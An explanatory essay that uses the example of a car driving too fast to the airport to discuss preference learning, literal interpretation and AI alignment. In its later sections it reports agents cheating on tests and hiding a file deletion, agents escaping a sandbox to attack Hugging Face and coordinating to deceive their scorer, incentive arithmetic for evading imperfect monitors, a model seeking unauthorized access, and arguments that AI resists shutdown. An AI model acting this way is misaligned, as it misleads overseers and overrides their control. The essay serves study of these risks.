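Passengers differ in how easily they get sick and in how much they mind. Mo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving*, tried to learn how much weight each passenger gives to speed, comfort and motion sickness. They simulated three passengers, each at low, medium and high susceptibility to sickness. Alice cares only about speed, Bob balances speed against comfort and sickness, and Zoey wants speed until she has noticeable symptoms, when her satisfaction collapses. The program compared pairs of trips and searched for weights that would explain which trip the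 passenger preferred.

Average satisfaction rose in seven of the nine cases. The worst failure was for Zoey at high susceptibility. In one of her four test drives, the car slightly exceeded her threshold for 7.75 seconds, and her average score fell from 0.746 to −33.250. In a weighted sum, a little more sickness makes the trip a little worse, so the sum can't represent a passenger for whom one particular increase in sickness ruins the trip.

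### Limits, questions and inference

A hard limit would suit Zoey better, because she wouldn't cross her threshold for any amount of speed. Limits also suit wishes that nearly everyone shares, such as not hitting pedestrians. But strict rules fail too. Dragan notes that crossing double lines is technically illegal in California, although people would sometimes want a car to do it.

Limits can also conflict with one another. Mo and colleagues gave their car a separate safety program that checked each plan and overrode any that it predicted would cause a collision or take the car off the road. The car had no collisions in thousands of simulated drives, but it sometimes exceeded its normal limits on motion when this program or the planner's backup routine took control. Sideways acceleration peaked at 11.7 metres per second squared, more than the acceleration due to gravity and over five times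 the normal limit of 2.2.

Another remedy is to ask the passenger, as Dietterich and Horvitz proposed. Russell and his colleagues have studied when a machine should do this, and Quanta Magazine explains their argument with a robot that is deciding whether to book a woman an expensive hotel room. The robot estimates that the room could be worth anything from −40 to +60 to her, and that booking it without asking has an expected value of +10. Doing nothing is worth 0. If the robot asks first, she can refuse whenever the value is negative, which raises the expected value to +18 if every value in the range is equally likely.

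Russell has applied the same idea to a car going to the airport. In a talk reported by UC San Diego, he said that a conventional machine would pursue this objective regardless of the consequences and wouldn't let anyone turn it off, because then it would fail at the task. In Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, from 2016, he explained that a machine that is unsure what people want benefits from being switched off, because it understands that a person would do this to stop it from acting against human values.

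Asking has practical limits. Before setting off, the car can ask when the flight leaves, but it can't stop to ask a question in the middle of a bend. The passenger also may not know what speed will make him sick until he feels sick.

Russell later wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that we have very little chance of specifying objectives completely and correctly in the real world. Dragan says researchers have generally moved from writing objectives to learning them from people. One method is inverse reinforcement learning, which Russell began developing in 1998. Ordinary reinforcement learning finds actions that earn a given reward, while the inverse method uses someone's actions to work out what reward they seem to be pursuing.

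A single action can have many explanations. In *Friendly AI*, an excerpt from *Life 3.0*, Tegmark (2017) imagines an AI that watches a firefighter run into a burning building and save a baby boy. The AI might conclude that she values his life enough to risk her own, that she was freezing and wanted to warm up, or that she needed the exercise. If it knew nothing else about firefighters, fires or babies, it couldn't tell which explanation was correct. Tegmark says the hope is that watching many people in many situations will settle such questions. Similarly, someone who drives to the airport at 140 km/h might be late or might enjoy driving fast, and watching them drive home would help show which.

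More observations don't always remove the ambiguity. Mo and colleagues found that different sets of weights could explain the same preferences, because hard acceleration is uncomfortable in itself and also causes sickness later. When Zoey was highly susceptible to sickness, the program gave sickness a weight of only 0.059 and acceleration a weight of 0.331, even though her satisfaction depended on sickness and not directly on acceleration.

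OpenAI suggested fixing the boat's behavior by having the program imitate human players, since nearly all of them would try to finish the race. For driving, Knox and colleagues point out that many methods that learn from people learn only how much weight to give each item on a list, and people still have to choose the items. If nobody includes comfort, watching more drivers won't add it. Knox and colleagues also see no apparent way to check a learned objective without already knowing the correct one.

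People's behaviour can also be a poor guide to what they want. Russell wrote in Scientific American that people are irrational, inconsistent and weak-willed, so a car that watches someone speed and tailgate may be learning a bad habit. He also told Quanta Magazine that preferences can change suddenly with mood or circumstances. Mo and colleagues assumed each passenger's preferences stayed fixed during learning, but someone who is late for a flight on Monday may have two hours to spare before a flight on Friday.

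## Does the example still hold for AI that understands what people mean?

A car that minimizes only journey time has no information about whether its passenger minds being sick. Today's language models have this information because they learn from enormous amounts of text in which people complain about such things. The main objection to the airport example is that any machine capable of that drive would have it too.

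### The objection from understanding

The institute calls its car intelligent, and the helicopters are still chasing it when it arrives, so it has presumably stayed ahead of the police. To do that, it must predict which roads officers will block and how other drivers will react to a siren. A machine that can predict how strangers will behave should also be able to tell that its own passenger doesn't want to arrive covered in vomit. On this view, the example requires a car that is highly intelligent yet fails to understand something obvious.

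In his 2019 essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker makes this argument about larger disasters. An AI told to maintain the water level behind a dam floods a town, and one told to make paper clips turns everything within reach into paper clips. He calls these scenarios "self-refuting" because they require people who can design an all-powerful AI but would give it control of the universe without testing it. They also require an AI that can work out how to rewire brains but causes havoc through "elementary blunders of misunderstanding". Pinker says that intelligence consists of weighing conflicting goals and working out what a speaker means from context, so these abilities aren't extras that engineers might forget to install.

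In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Loosemore (2014) had already attacked a scenario from MIRI in which a superintelligence told to maximize human happiness rewires people to be happiest sitting in jars. He writes that most of us would question the sanity of a person who proposed this, yet MIRI calls the machine superintelligent.

He then imagines the programmers objecting that the machine's reasoning can go wrong, and that a plan which conflicts with their intentions is a perfect example. The scenario works only if the machine replies "I don't care." Loosemore thinks this is incoherent, because a superintelligence would know that its concepts are imprecise and its calculations fallible. He uses the name "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility" for the assumption that it would still trust its conclusions absolutely.

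In *Life 3.0*, the passenger complains only after he arrives, so the car never has to respond to an objection during the drive. If he had shouted at the first bend and the car had kept cornering just as hard, it would have been ignoring a clear instruction, not obeying one literally.

### Understanding a wish and acting on it

The usual reply is that a machine can know what someone wants without doing it. Loosemore quotes an early version of this reply by Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, who had imagined an AI trained to recognize smiling faces that fills the galaxy with tiny molecular smileys. The AI researcher Bill Hibbard answered that an AI able to control the galaxy could surely tell a smiley from a human face. Yudkowsky replied that people who say this imagine a "ghost-in-the-machine" that reads its own code and corrects the programmer's mistakes, while in his view the AI has only the code.

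Loosemore points out that programmers could add code that checks each plan with them first. Yudkowsky had thought of this and liked it, but warned that an AI might satisfy the check by rewiring the programmers' brains until they approved. Loosemore asks why an AI that must consult people before acting would rewire their brains before consulting them. That is a good answer to the brain-rewiring story, but a weaker one to Yudkowsky's other point, that programmers can also get the checking code wrong.

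Tegmark divides the alignment of a superintelligence into three problems: making AI learn our goals, adopt them and retain them. He uses the car example only for the first. For the second, he asks readers to think of their least favourite politicians, whose goals they understand but don't share. For the third, he imagines an AI that is told to maximize the number of people whose souls go to heaven and later discovers there is no such thing as a soul. The AI learned and adopted the goal, but the goal no longer makes sense to it.

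If Pinker is right that capable machines will understand people's intentions well, getting AI to learn our goals should become easier as AI improves, and the car will become a worse illustration of the danger. Getting AI to adopt and retain those goals would still be a problem. Tegmark also expects adoption to become harder as AI gets smarter. We can easily switch off and change an AI that is too simple to understand our goals, but one that understands them perfectly may be powerful enough to stop us from changing it.

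Pinker supplies a premise for this reply. When he argues that AI would have no reason to enslave people, he writes that "Being smart is not the same as wanting something", and that goals have a source other than intelligence. If so, a machine clever enough to recognize the passenger's wish doesn't automatically have the goal of granting it. Pinker expects engineers to give it that goal, because they develop technology in small steps, test it and keep adjusting it for safety. Evidence from current systems can support or weaken this claim about engineering.

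Loosemore also blames the disaster scenarios on the design of the imagined machine, which reasons by formal logic from explicitly written goals. He prefers systems in which many weak constraints act together, as in the brain, so that no single badly worded goal can determine what the system does. Language models are much closer to this second design, since they are neural networks and nobody writes their goals into them line by line. But developers also train them with numerical rewards, and a reward can be misspecified just as a written goal can.

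### How current models read an unclear request

Developers now tell their models in writing not to take instructions as literally as the institute's car does. In its Model Spec, OpenAI asks its models to consider the intent and context of an instruction as well as its wording. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic warns against interpreting requests too literally or too liberally. For example, someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several options, so giving only one may be too literal. Someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want its content changed. The constitution also covers preferences that users wouldn't think to mention, such as staying in the programming language they are already using. The passenger's wish not to be sick is another such preference.

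Developers partly choose how literally their models interpret requests. In its prompting guide for GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, OpenAI said that the model followed instructions more literally than its predecessors, which had guessed more freely at what people meant. A company that builds software on a model may prefer this because it can control the result more precisely.

Researchers have also connected language models to cars. In *Personalized Autonomous Driving with Large Language Models* (2024), by Can Cui and colleagues at Purdue University, the system treated a remark about being in a hurry as an indirect request to drive faster. But even if a language model understands the remark, its knowledge of motion sickness can't affect how the car takes a bend if it passes only a target speed to the program that steers.

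Some users complain of the opposite fault. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehavior by AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps, often by using other software. The project labels 43.4 percent of the reports as "overeagerness", which presumably means doing more than the user asked, and 6.0 percent as reward hacking. An overeager car might rebook its passenger on a later flight so it could drive gently. Nobody has verified the reports, an AI assigned the labels, and people who post complaints aren't typical users, so the figures don't measure how common either fault is.

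One real trip to an airport resembles the example but has a different cause. In January 2025, CBS News reported that a driverless Waymo taxi in Arizona had kept circling a car park while its passenger, Mike Johns, was trying to catch a flight. He filmed himself asking customer support to stop the car. Waymo said a software update had since fixed the problem. A routing fault had kept the taxi from heading to its destination, so the incident better illustrates Dietterich's worry about unreliable algorithms than the institute's example of a car that follows its instruction too literally.

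### Cheating by models that appear to know better

If specification gaming came only from misunderstanding, it should fade as models get better at reading intentions. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the AI testing company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, includes a measure of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios and averaged the share of runs in which each model cheated. The averages ranged from 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

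The individual figures are rough. Faisal reports that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times, and that Claude Opus 5.5's rate of 4.1 percent could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. This uncertainty is far too small to explain the difference between the best and worst models. That difference suggests that developers can greatly reduce cheating, at least in situations like the ones tested, which gives some support to Pinker's confidence in engineers.

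One of Gray Swan's cases closely resembles the airport example. Someone asked an agent to free up space in a build cache, a store of files that several programming teams shared. The agent did so by deleting a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion. This description doesn't show whether the agent failed to recognize that the file mattered or recognized it and deleted the file anyway.

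*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a controlled study by the security company Dreadnode, comes closer to separating those explanations. Dreadnode tested 22 models on 23 hacking exercises under three sets of instructions, for a total of 1,518 runs. When the instructions had no rule against cheating, models cheated in 37.1 percent of the successful runs. They searched the internet for published solutions or read the answer from the test's files. The second set of instructions told models to solve the exercise legitimately and not to look up the solution. The strictest set listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure.

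Under the strictest instructions, the rate of cheating fell from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. If the models had cheated only because they took an incomplete request literally, telling them not to cheat should have solved the problem, and it mostly did, though the threat of failure may have helped as well as the clearer wording. But literal obedience can't explain the cheating that remained, because the instructions explicitly prohibited it. Eight models still passed exercises by cheating under the strictest version, and the warnings increased cheating in four. Cheating also shifted from web searches towards probing the test's infrastructure.

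Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for signs that models recognize when they are cheating. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model AISI tested tried to cheat in its hacking exercises. In some runs, a model's written reasoning considered whether an action would be cheating, and the model then took it. In many others, the reasoning didn't mention the issue. When AISI questioned the models afterwards, they called their cheating wrong less than half the time and often described it as allowed. AISI thinks some of these cases may be genuine misunderstandings. It found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more or less, and concluded that training methods matter a great deal.

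*When agents prefer hacking to failure*, a course experiment, tested four models on 24 variations of a sorting task, some of them impossible. On the impossible ones, the agents often cheated to pass the tests, even when instructed not to, and often acknowledged being dishonest.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, with 20,111 agents, on how agents respond to one another's cheating. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent of the agents cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. This is fairly close to literal obedience, since the agents met the standard they were given. Vaid then showed agents a teammate's cheat and varied only its label. Nearly every agent copied a cheat labelled "accepted", but most also copied one labelled "rejected", even though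 that label made clear that the cheat was unwelcome.

### Why training can produce this

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated computer environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Faisal, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the program that scored them.

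*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) uses this incident to ask why a model would act against safety instructions it appears to understand. The paper analyses training in which an agent earns reward for completing its mission and loses some when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a rule. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forbidden shortcut earns 10 points, the permitted route earns 4, and the agent loses 20 points if caught. If the monitor catches one violation in five, the shortcut earns 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 6 points on average, so training favours it. The permitted route earns more only if the monitor catches more than 30 percent of violations.

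A better monitor can help, but training can also make the agent better at avoiding detection. Baum worries that the agent learns to treat a safety rule as an obstacle rather than as evidence of what people want. A driver treats the speed limit the same way when he thinks of a speeding fine as the price of arriving early. Baum adds that an agent may learn to respect rules only in situations that resemble its safety training. This would explain how a model could answer questions about a rule correctly yet break it during a task.

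His argument concerns incentives and doesn't show what goes on inside any particular model. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, warns against confusing reward hacking with reasoning about reward. The boat in CoastRunners hacked its reward without any concept of what a reward was. A coding model might reason about reward without hacking it, avoiding cheating only because it expects a grader to notice. Apollo Research and OpenAI developed a test for whether training makes models care about pleasing their grader. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce their effect in the open model Olmo 3 and couldn't, so reward training evidently doesn't affect every model in the same way.

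These studies show that a model can pursue a reward or a test score even when this goes against a plainly stated wish. They provide little evidence about literal obedience to a passenger, because nearly all the tasks involve software and the experimenters often provided a tempting shortcut. The worst of these results are more like a car that ignores an order to slow down than the institute's car, which does everything it is told.

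### From the car to superintelligence

Taking words too literally doesn't explain why the AI in the institute's geoengineering project would resist being stopped. Like Hawking, Tegmark explains such resistance with Omohundro's argument, which he illustrates with a computer game in which a robot's only goal is to save sheep from a wolf. A robot that runs into a bomb rescues no more sheep, so avoiding bombs helps it achieve its goal. Exploring to find a shorter path also helps, as does picking up a potion that makes it faster and a gun to shoot the wolf. Nobody programmed the robot to protect itself or collect possessions. Tegmark concludes that a superintelligence will resist being shut down if it must keep running to achieve its goal, which is true of almost all goals.

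Russell has applied the same reasoning to a trip to the airport, but the argument is weak for an ordinary car. To resist being switched off, the car would have to predict that someone was about to do it, have a way to prevent it, and rank finishing the trip above obeying. A trip also ends after about half an hour, after which the car gains nothing by staying on. Tegmark is most worried about goals without an end, such as playing Go as well as possible, for which more computing power is always useful.

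Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, combine this argument with the reply to Pinker. They write that an AI might recognize what its designers want and still follow the objective they gave it. A superintelligence with such an objective could copy itself across the internet or persuade people to leave it switched on. They don't treat this as certain, citing a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large risk to human survival or that it poses none.

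Pinker rejects the idea that intelligent machines would seek power. He says that people want to dominate rivals and amass resources because they evolved by natural selection, which is competitive, and that no law makes intelligent systems into "ruthless megalomaniacs". This answers anyone who thinks ambition comes with intelligence, but the sheep robot picks up the gun because it helps save sheep, not out of ambition. Pinker's practical objection is stronger. An AI would need people to build its processors and give it control of machinery, and he expects them to test it before they do.

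Loosemore objects to how confidently Steve Omohundro wrote in 2008 that AI "will resist being turned off" unless its designers take special precautions. Loosemore believes this prediction assumes a logical kind of AI, and in 2014 nobody had built a human-level machine of that kind. He contrasts this with the existence of about seven billion people, whom he counts as working examples of his preferred design. He is right that the argument depends on how single-mindedly a system pursues its goal. But the comparison with people offers little reassurance here, since most of them would object strongly to being switched off.

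Recent incidents support part of Tegmark's argument. AISI set a model a hacking exercise that was impossible because of a configuration mistake. The model kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems, which set off a security alert. AISI says the attempt did no damage but could have succeeded against less secure systems. Like the agents that attacked Hugging Face, this model sought unauthorized access because it would help with its task. Pinker's account of power-seeking doesn't predict this, since the model had no rivals to dominate. But neither incident involved an AI fighting its own shutdown.

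Tegmark mentions corrigibility as a possible solution. A corrigible AI could still misread a request as badly as the car does, but people could switch it off before it finished. He writes that they could then adjust its goals and try again.
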